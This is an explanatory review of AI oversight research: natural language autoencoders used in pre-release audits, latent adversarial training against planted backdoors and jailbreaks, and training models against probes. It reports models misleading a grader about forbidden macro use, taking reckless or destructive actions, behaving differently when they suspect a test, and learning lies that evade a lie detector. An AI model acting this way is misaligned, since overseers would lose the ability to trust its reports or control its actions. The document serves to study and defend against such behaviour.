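In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the Haiku model with the hidden objective, using different sets of tools. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford paper. With the NLA but no access to the target's training data, the agent found the objective in 12–15% of runs. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. These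 rates are not comparable with the 2025 agent's 13%, because that agent ran on a different model and had different tools.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and used the NLA on the reply. The NLA described the behaviour as an example of known biases in reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected it with the model's other habits. The NLA thus helped the agent find a hidden motive, but not the data behind it.

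However, the researchers trained the NLA on a layer of this model that earlier work had shown to contain information about reward-model biases. An NLA trained on a later layer produced descriptions of some of the odd preferences but none of reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA's weights also came from the target, so they already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Even with these advantages, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs.

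When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the paper, it did well, and the NLA didn't improve its results. When it could search all the training data, it did worse, because it expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped in that case.

### Findings in audits before release

Anthropic also used NLAs on models in which nobody had planted a problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue, and well before the model switched languages. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found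 such examples.

In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, also showed that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation.

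The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. During training, the model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader with the line. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were wrong.

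Perhaps the most important use of NLAs in these audits was to detect when a model suspected that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did until researchers suppressed that recognition. For Opus 4.6, the researchers read NLA descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports that they counted 16% of the transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never voiced a suspicion. They counted 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use.

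Nobody can check these figures directly, since the model's real belief is unknown, but they changed as expected. They rose when researchers strengthened the activation pattern associated with being tested, fell when researchers weakened it, and tended to fall when researchers made the tests more realistic. The figures are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model suspects it is being tested. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it might be in a test, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a long answer.

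These findings matter when a company judges its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think its models are unlikely to have a severe and pervasive fault that nobody has noticed. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Planted and unplanned problems

Researchers can measure how often an audit fails only when the problems are planted. Anthropic knows that NLAs helped explain the Russian answers, but it has no list of the other faults in Opus 4.6, so it cannot calculate what share the audit found. However, success with planted problems may not predict success with real ones.

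Planted problems may be easier to find than faults that develop over a whole training run, which may be more diffuse. *AuditBench* cites evidence that training a model on a narrow subject changes a small part of its activations in a way that researchers can easily read. The Haiku model was also unusual because documents in its training data described its motive. A goal that a model developed without such documents might be harder for an NLA to describe.

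In another respect, the planted problems may be harder to find than unplanned ones, because researchers trained the models in both *AuditBench* and the Haiku game to keep their behaviour secret. Many unplanned faults are visible to anyone who reads the transcript. For those faults, an overseer needs to know why the model behaved as it did, and a tool is useful only if it shows something the transcript doesn't.

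Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They used an AI agent to search ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviour and then find its cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a programming error that appeared to come from misleading parameter names. The researchers could check this by changing the names and running the model again. They collected thousands of such investigations, then asked another AI system, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. This system saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle.

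None of the three tools helped the predictor make better predictions, although the researchers had chosen them because each had helped in earlier games with planted problems. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. They almost never indicated that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. The NLA's description helped in the programming case, but in other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one.

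The tools may still help with some unplanned problems. The behaviours here were mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a plan to fool a grader may leave a clearer trace. The task was also to predict the effect of an edit, whereas the auditor in the earlier games had to find an unknown behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues did not find it encouraging that the tools gave no advantage when the causes were simple and easy to check.

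The researchers drew a lesson for Anthropic's own audits, where an NLA may indicate that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought otherwise, which the NLA's description alone cannot establish. They recommend testing this by changing the prompt or the activations, though it is often hard to change one belief without changing anything else. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tool's findings with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the overseer gained from looking inside the model.

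## What became of adversarial training on a network's internal states?

An overseer who finds a fault in a model still has to remove it. Relaxed adversarial training was meant to find and remove faults, even those that no adversary could trigger with a real input. Researchers have so far tested simpler methods. Some methods gave human adversaries better tools, and others let an automated adversary change the model's activations directly.

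### Human adversaries with a tool

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. Christiano had proposed the project. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury. The researchers treated an injury that the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

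Contractors attacked the classifier by writing descriptions of injuries that it would classify as harmless, and the researchers trained it on these examples. The researchers also built a tool to help contractors find such examples faster. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's injury score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score the most.

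The tool made only slight use of the classifier's internals. To decide which words to highlight, it calculated how much a small change in each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, would affect the classifier's score. This required access to the weights, but contractors learned only which words mattered, not how the classifier processed them. The list of replacements required only a second language model and the classifier's scores. The researchers did not test the two features separately, so the study does not show whether looking inside the classifier helped.

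| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, and the failures they found tended to be milder. But the team had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, as in 99.999%, and a person with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

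Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. It missed so few because its threshold was very strict, which also made it reject about a quarter of the harmless texts.

The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant injuries, and the researchers could still write some that it failed to flag. The researchers later suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The classifier was also small, and many of its failures probably happened because it did not understand that someone had been hurt. Christiano would have called these benign failures. The study is therefore weak evidence about a model that understands the situation and misbehaves anyway.

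Ziegler saw a loose connection between the two measurements and deceptive alignment. Tests on ordinary stories check for rare, random failures, while the contractors' attacks are closer to what a deceptive model might wait for, a clear sign that training is over.

### Behaviour with a hidden trigger

To imitate a model that waits for a sign, researchers can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan. They train the model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular keyword. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2024 finding by Hubinger and others that adversarial training could fail to remove such behaviour and even entrench it.

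Given Christiano's argument for relaxing the adversary's task, we would expect this failure to remove it when the adversary cannot produce the trigger.

Knowing one trigger may not be enough to remove a planted behaviour either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard defences could teach an image classifier to ignore a known trigger, but other triggers still set off the behaviour. It concludes that an effective defence has to act on the network's internal representations.

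### Changing the activations

Adam Jermyn had described a defence of this kind in 2022. *Latent Adversarial Training* presents it as a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes M's activations partway through a computation, and the developers train M to behave well anyway. For example, the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 may have activations that represent whether the factors are present. An adversary that can change those activations could trigger the misbehaviour without having the factors.

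The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it could rewrite the last layer and make M output any word, which no amount of training could prevent. Jermyn suggested barring the adversary from changing the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer, and capping the size of each change.

Later experiments mostly limited the total size of the change. Let f be the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it, so that the normal output for an input x is g(f(x)). The adversary adds a list of numbers δ, called a perturbation, to the activations f(x). The developers then solve

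min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, yᵢ is the desired answer to training example xᵢ, and the loss L is high when the output is far from that answer. For each example, the adversary looks for the perturbation of size at most c that causes the highest loss. The developers look for the weights that minimize the sum of these worst losses.

The size ‖δ‖ is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 6 therefore lets the adversary change one activation by 6, or 36 activations by 1 each.

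A single update has four steps:

1. The developers run the model on some examples and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. The adversary works out which small change to δ would raise the loss fastest, and makes it. If δ is now over the limit, the adversary scales it down. With a limit of 1, for example, a perturbation of (0.9, 1.2) has a size of 1.5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. The adversary repeats the second step a fixed number of times.
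4. The developers keep δ as it is and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

Each update changes the weights, so the next one needs a new perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a limit of 6 and perturbed the model at four points. In each round, the adversary took 16 steps and the model took four.

### Perturbations and pseudo-inputs

A perturbation, like a pseudo-input, can stand in for an input that nobody can write down. Unlike a pseudo-input, which is a description that an overseer has to assess, a perturbation is a list of numbers that nobody has to understand. The adversary can be a simple search procedure with no goals, and M does not help to judge itself, so the recursion problem does not arise.

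However, Casper and colleagues point out that a perturbation can produce patterns of activations that no input could. Developers may then train M to cope with states it will never be in, and weaken its other abilities in the process. To reduce this risk, the researchers kept every perturbed activation within the range they saw in the same batch of ordinary examples.

One reader of Jermyn's proposal pointed out that the size limit could also prevent the adversary from finding the most important failures. Suppose the activation that registers the factors of RSA-2048 is normally 0, rises to 100 when they are present, and makes M misbehave above 50. An adversary with a limit of 6 cannot raise this activation enough directly. It could perturb an earlier layer, where small changes might add up to a large one. But it might then have to find activations that would register in M as the real factors,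 which could be as hard as finding the factors.

Another reader asked why M would not learn to scramble its internals so that the adversary could find nothing to change. Jermyn agreed that training would push M toward this, but hoped that M could become robust instead. Jermyn also thought the method would be useless once a model was skilled at deception, so it would have to be used from the start, while the switch was still easy to find.

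### The first experiments

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on three tasks, comparing it with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. For each task, they planted eight triggers in a model and then trained it further on data without the triggers.

Making a model robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers therefore repeated the training with different size limits, plotted the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, and measured the area under the resulting curve. With the image classifier ResNet-50, latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for triggers that were small patches. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of a photograph.

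The second task used Redwood's injury data and the same type of classifier. Here the advantage was only about 1%, both against attacks written by people and on planted triggers. The difference may be small because the two methods were more alike in this experiment. Searching for real text is slow, so the ordinary version perturbed the embeddings instead, while the latent version perturbed layer 3 of the network's 24 layers.

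On the third task, text generation with Llama-2-7b-chat, latent adversarial training was better at removing the triggers with one collection of conversations as training data, while ordinary adversarial training was better at removing the same triggers with another. Under some settings, all three methods entrenched the planted behaviour. The researchers also found that latent adversarial training was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they knew of no principled way to set the size limit.

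### A targeted adversary

The adversary in these experiments pushed the model away from the right answer in whatever direction raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had it push towards a particular bad answer, ỹ:

min_{‖δ‖ ≤ c} L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

For a dangerous request, ỹ might be a helpful reply and y might be a refusal. The developers then train the model to refuse despite the perturbation.

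The researchers first tested resistance to jailbreaks. After ordinary training to refuse, the most effective type of attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 14.3% of the time. When they trained the model with perturbations added to the embeddings and to four later layers, the highest success rate for any type of attack was 6.8%. The model then scored 61.3% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.9% after ordinary training.

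The method also required relatively little computation. On Llama 2 7B, it took nine times as much as refusal training alone. A strong form of ordinary adversarial training, which has to search for real text, took 6,558 times as much as refusal training and did better than the method on only one measure. It also used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the method.

A second experiment comes closer to Hubinger's concern. Other researchers had planted triggers for harmful answers in five language models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models without using the triggers, then scored their answers for safety. One model initially scored −7.0 on prompts with the trigger. Training without perturbations raised this to −1.3, and targeted latent adversarial training raised it to 2.8, close to the 3.9 the model then scored without the trigger. Another model improved only from −4.6 to 0.0, also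 compared with 3.9 without the trigger.

The evidence does not fully support the researchers' suggestion that their method solved the problem Hubinger and others demonstrated in 2024. The adversary did not need the trigger, but it did need examples of harmful text as targets, so someone had to know roughly what the model would do once triggered. An overseer who suspects a hidden goal may have no such examples. The study also used only simple keyword triggers and models with no more than 10 billion parameters.

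However, the researchers started with models that already had a backdoor, whereas Jermyn wanted to prevent deception from forming. Nobody has shown that perturbing activations throughout training would prevent it, but prevention might be easier than removing an established behaviour.

A third experiment suggests that the method may hide a capability without removing it. The researchers tried to make the model Zephyr-7B forget potentially dangerous biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with an existing method and to 26.9% when they added perturbations, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then trained each version up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Scores rose to 63.0% for the version made without perturbations and 55.4% for the version made with them, so most of the knowledge must have remained.

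### Better perturbations and wider coverage

Some researchers have tried to make the perturbations more meaningful. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) trains a model against changes to a "refusal feature", a pattern of activations connected with refusing harmful requests. An overseer could understand such a change, which brings the method a little closer to using pseudo-inputs. The trained model still failed on some attacks, often those worded very differently from the instructions used to find the feature.

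Other work has tried to reduce the computation this training needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) searches for perturbations on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory for why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks written in real text. For a simplified kind of language model, it proves an upper bound on the error under attack, and the bound falls as the perturbations used in training get larger.

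The most important follow-up for an overseer is *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026). It notes that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings of a request, and attributes this to training sets that cover too little of what people might plausibly ask. Hu and colleagues therefore use a second language model to generate a wide range of likely prompts and answers, and combine these with perturbations of the embeddings. They report substantially higher robustness than previous methods achieved.

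More examples give the adversary more starting points, but each perturbation still reaches only states near one of them. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) produces more varied perturbations but acknowledges the same limitation. Adding numbers to activations moves them in a straight line from a normal state, and real attacks may lead to states that no short straight line reaches.

Developers who have already found a trigger can try editing the weights directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, use a model's activations to estimate the direction behind a planted behaviour, then change the weights to suppress it. Their method had the lowest average rate of triggered behaviour among the defences they compared, and a rate of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. But it requires a known trigger, so it does not help an overseer find one.

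### The missing estimate of likelihood

Latent adversarial training drops the amplified overseer described in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* but keeps the basic structure, in which an adversary searches a wider space than that of real inputs and training corrects what it finds.

| Task | Relaxed adversarial training | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a situation | Amp(M) describes a class of inputs | A search procedure changes the activations |
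| Judge the behaviour | Amp(M) decides whether it is unacceptable | A loss function compares it with prepared answers |
| Estimate how likely the situation is | Amp(M) estimates its probability in deployment | No estimate, only a limit on the size of the change |
| Correct the model | Training lowers the penalty | Training lowers the worst loss found |

Prepared answers make the method fast, but they require someone to know in advance what good behaviour looks like for each example. Amplification was supposed to help with tasks where people do not know this.

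The lack of a probability estimate in latent adversarial training matters even more. Hubinger's penalty gives almost no weight to a situation that will never occur, whereas latent adversarial training can give it more weight than a common one. Suppose one perturbation imitates a situation that will come up in a tenth of conversations and causes a loss of 4, while another matches no possible input and causes a loss of 5. The adversary will choose the second, and the developers will train the model on it. A situation that is common in deployment but produces activations far from those in training may lie outside the limit and be left out of the adversary's search entirely.

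The generated prompts that Hu and colleagues use restore part of this judgement, because the second model favours likely prompts. But it learned what is likely from existing data, so it cannot be used to estimate how probable it is that somebody will publish the factors of RSA-2048, or that the trained model will detect that training has ended.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) suggests a way to check for deceptive alignment without predicting deployment so exactly. Developers would choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate the chance that the model does something catastrophic on an input drawn from it. To avoid false alarms, they would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues made such an estimate, so they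 could show that a model had become more robust but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

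## What happens when a model is trained against a detector that reads its internals?

Latent adversarial training uses a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour but scores only the model's answer. In relaxed adversarial training, the unacceptability penalty depends on what the overseer finds inside the model. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether training on this penalty would make a model better behaved or only harder to inspect.

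Christiano had warned that such training might remove only the failures the tools could detect. He thought developers should try it only if they had a great deal of faith in their tools. Otherwise, they should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and rework the whole project.

One reader objected that M might only learn to look acceptable, and thought this would amount to training it to be deceptively aligned. Hubinger answered that it would only be overfitting as long as M was not yet trying to deceive anyone.

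Several groups have tested that answer on ordinary models, using probes. Their experiments leave out the amplified overseer and the pseudo-inputs, and test only whether a detector that reads a model's internals gives a useful training signal and whether it still works after training.

### Two ways past a probe

Developers can use a probe's score in training in several ways. They can add it to the loss and backpropagate through the probe, which shows how the activations would have to change to lower the score. They can make it part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and learns to repeat those that earn high reward. Or they can use it only to decide which of two answers the model should learn to prefer.

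A model can lower the score a detector gives it by changing its activations or its words, without behaving any better. The change in activations can be simple. Suppose a probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless answers a score of −2, and flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 4, harmful answers score −2 and harmless ones −6. The probe then flags nothing, although the model behaves as before. The scores are still 4 apart, so a new probe that flagged anything above −4 would separate the answers perfectly.

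Developers can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy reads the new model's output. The new model's activations then have no effect on its score. But the new model may still learn to word a lie so that the probe does not detect it.

### Lies that a detector misses

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied evasion through wording. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

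The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They simulated labellers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth but usually reject a lie that the probe has flagged. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. The labellers therefore chose an undetected lie over the truth in 73% of comparisons, so a model did best by lying without triggering the probe.

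They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels by two methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. The table shows the results for three of the trained models.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
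|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The model lied 93% of the time, even though the probe catches 57% of randomly chosen lies, because it tried out many answers and almost all the lies it settled on scored below the probe's threshold. Random lies would have earned less than the truth. If the probe catches a share p of them, their average reward is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which is less than the truth's reward of 1 whenever p is above one third. At 57%, the average is only 0.29.

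Models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers once the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of their answers for any realistic probe, and lied gradually more often as the probe got worse. A DPO model never tries out its own lies during training, so it has little chance to discover which ones the probe misses.

Honesty also depended on how closely the developers kept the model to its starting point. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward:

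reward − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from a reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. The penalty encouraged honesty only because the reference model was mostly honest. If the reference model had a hidden goal, the same penalty would help preserve that goal.

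Many of the deceptive GRPO models' lies scored just under the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so an overseer with a lower threshold could have caught them but would also have had more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe that catches over 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping the model close to an honest reference model, and keeping another monitor out of training to check for evasion.

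The first recommendation is hard to meet outside a tidy dataset. The researchers' probe caught about 91% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%, while even the best FIBS probe caught a much smaller share of harmful steps in SHADE-Arena at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers were also unsure whether their results would hold for larger models. Probes tend to work better on larger models, but a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use low values of β.

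Taufeeque and colleagues later used deception probes to penalise reward hacking during reinforcement learning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites this work and Cundy and Gleave's as evidence that training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of behaving better, depending on the detector's quality, the training method and the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

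The probe's design may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) describes work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning. Probes that focused on the most telling words in an answer, instead of averaging over all of them, were harder to evade.

### Toxic replies and false claims

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to reply politely to toxic comments. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least toxic as the good example and the most toxic as the bad one. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they had an ordinary classifier pick the examples from the text.

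Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Afterwards, the researchers tested detection with probes they had kept out of training and with new probes trained on the finished model.

| Who picked the examples | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

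Toxicity was easier to detect after training with probes than after training without them, the opposite of what critics would expect. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe reads in order to learn from its scores. A simpler explanation for the lack of evasion is that the probe had scored every reply before training began, so the model could gain nothing by changing its activations. That does not explain why the text classifier did more damage, but Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on only 100 comments.

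They also tried adding the probe's score directly to the loss while training the model to predict toxic text, so the rest of the loss rewarded the behaviour that the probe penalised. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the probe and to 35% with it. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942–0.958, compared with 0.974 for the model trained without them. New probes did about as well as before. The model had partly evaded the probes, and its behaviour had hardly improved.

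Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoided that conflict. Working at the interpretability company Goodfire, they used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first checked a large number of claims and corrections, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. Training then followed these steps:

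1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model is asked in a separate conversation to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. The probes for withdrawals and corrections score the reply, using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reply that score well.

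The complete system, which generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the best, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its first draft. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from placing them in the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model made roughly 30% fewer false claims when the researchers monitored it in the same way and placed its corrections in the text, so much of the benefit did not require training on the probes.

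Prasad and colleagues found no sign of evasion in the 360 training steps. The model made almost as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not simply become vague. When they ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the probes were just as good at choosing corrections, although the researchers checked this on only one training run. They concluded that learning to correct mistakes had been easier than learning to evade the probe, and warned that this might change with more training.

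Both the hallucination experiment and Cundy and Gleave's ran the probe on the original model, so that safeguard alone cannot explain why the first produced honest corrections and the second produced models that lied. The rest of the reward is a more likely reason. Cundy and Gleave's labellers preferred a good lie to the truth, while nothing in the hallucination experiment rewarded a false claim more than a true one. Many real tasks are closer to Cundy and Gleave's setup. For example, a coding model that cheats on a test earns the same reward as one that solves the problem, and does less work.

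The hallucination experiment also shows why developers want to train on internals. Over the first 300 steps, running the probes cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every correction would have cost about $344,000. Relaxed adversarial training needs cheap inspections, and a probe provides them once an expensive judge has labelled enough examples.

A score computed from a model's internals is useful only if it tracks what the developers want. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested sparse autoencoder features as a reward for choosing a robot's next movements. The features were associated with success in a small pilot, and the researchers could easily pick movements that scored much higher on them, but the robot did not succeed more often. The score was a poor guide once the researchers selected for it, even though no training took place and the robot's model had no chance to learn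 to evade it.

### Refitting the probe as the model changes

The study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen is the most direct test of whether a model can evade detection by changing its activations. The researchers applied probes to the model during training and backpropagated through them. The probes provided the only signal about the desired behaviour, and the model saw no examples of good answers to harmful requests.

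For each word, the probe computes a score z from the activations h, and a positive score means that the answer looks harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, training minimises

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL

The first term reaches zero once every word scores −1 or lower. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was originally.

In the first experiments, the researchers tried to make two models harmless. One was a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and the other was a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request on a scale from 0 to 1.

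When the probes stayed fixed, their part of the loss fell to zero, but the StrongREJECT score remained above 0.40 for both models. This happened because the activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary, as in the example with scores of 2 and −2. The two groups remained just as distinct from each other, and a newly trained probe could still separate them.

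The researchers then refitted the probe after every change to the model. They ran the current model on the same labelled answers, recorded its new activations and trained the probe on them for up to 2,000 steps before changing the model again. Harmfulness now fell substantially, while general abilities stayed close to their original level. During training, the probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees. Shifting all the activations in the same direction no longer helped, because refitting the probe moved its boundary too.

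In the second set of experiments, the researchers trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to be more honest. Their labelled examples came from conversations in which a model was prompted to lie or to be truthful. They tested the result on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. One prompt was a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote the article, while a trained version objected that the animal was real.

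| Probes used in training | Honesty score on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes | 0.75 |

The answers stayed coherent and on topic. The gains are unlikely to come from evasion, because a separate language model judged honesty by reading the answers. But the researchers used scores on the same 100 prompts to choose which version of each model to report, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large.

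Training did not destroy the signal either. New probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model, but these figures come from lies told on instruction, like those in the probes' training data. On MASK, new probes scored 0.69–0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. Training had not made these lies much harder to detect, but the probes were already too unreliable for an overseer to depend on. Encouragingly, training on instructed lies reduced a kind of dishonesty that the probes detected poorly.

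The harmlessness results were less satisfactory. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other answers only appeared to help, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition. Such answers would be acceptable in Christiano's sense. But the loss only penalised certain activations and did not specify what a good answer would look like, so developers would need another signal to get good answers.

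The lack of refusals helped the models trained with refitted probes resist an attack that often makes models comply, which is to find the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and remove it. This attack raised the standard Llama model's StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the refitted models' scores by no more than 0.07. The refitted models also held up fairly well against two kinds of jailbreak. However, none of these attacks took the probes into account, and other researchers have shown that people can train models to evade activation monitors.

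### How far refitting resembles an overseer that keeps pace

Christiano wanted amplification to keep the overseer ahead of M throughout training. A fixed probe can fall behind as M changes, because it is fitted to M's activations only once. The refitted probe keeps up with M in one respect, because it learns where M's current activations represent a property that used to be represented elsewhere. Hubinger's critic proposed a similar detector, which would keep learning as the model it judged changed.

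But every refit uses the same labelled answers, so the probe learns nothing new about good and bad behaviour. Suppose M stops telling outright lies and starts to mislead people with carefully chosen facts. The labelled examples contain no such case, so refitting the probe would not teach it to flag this behaviour. An amplified overseer is supposed to notice that M is doing something unfamiliar, ask what it is for and decide whether to allow it. In the experiment, people had made all these judgements before training began.

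The probe also isn't better informed than M. It tracks one property, whereas Christiano's standard required the overseer to know everything relevant that M knows. A probe this limited was enough for models that did not appear to be deceptive, the case Hubinger's reply addressed. But a model that understood the refitting might be able to treat the labelled examples differently from its own plans, so that the probe would stay accurate on the examples but miss the plans.

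Refitting a probe to keep up with the model also takes compute. In the harmlessness experiments, the probes used 1,500 labelled answers, which the model had to process again after each update to provide current activations. Over 50 updates, the model processed labelled answers 75,000 times, but wrote only 800 answers for its own training. Processing an answer takes much less compute than writing one, and developers could refit the probe less often, but if it falls too far behind the model, it is in effect a fixed probe.

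### The "most forbidden technique"

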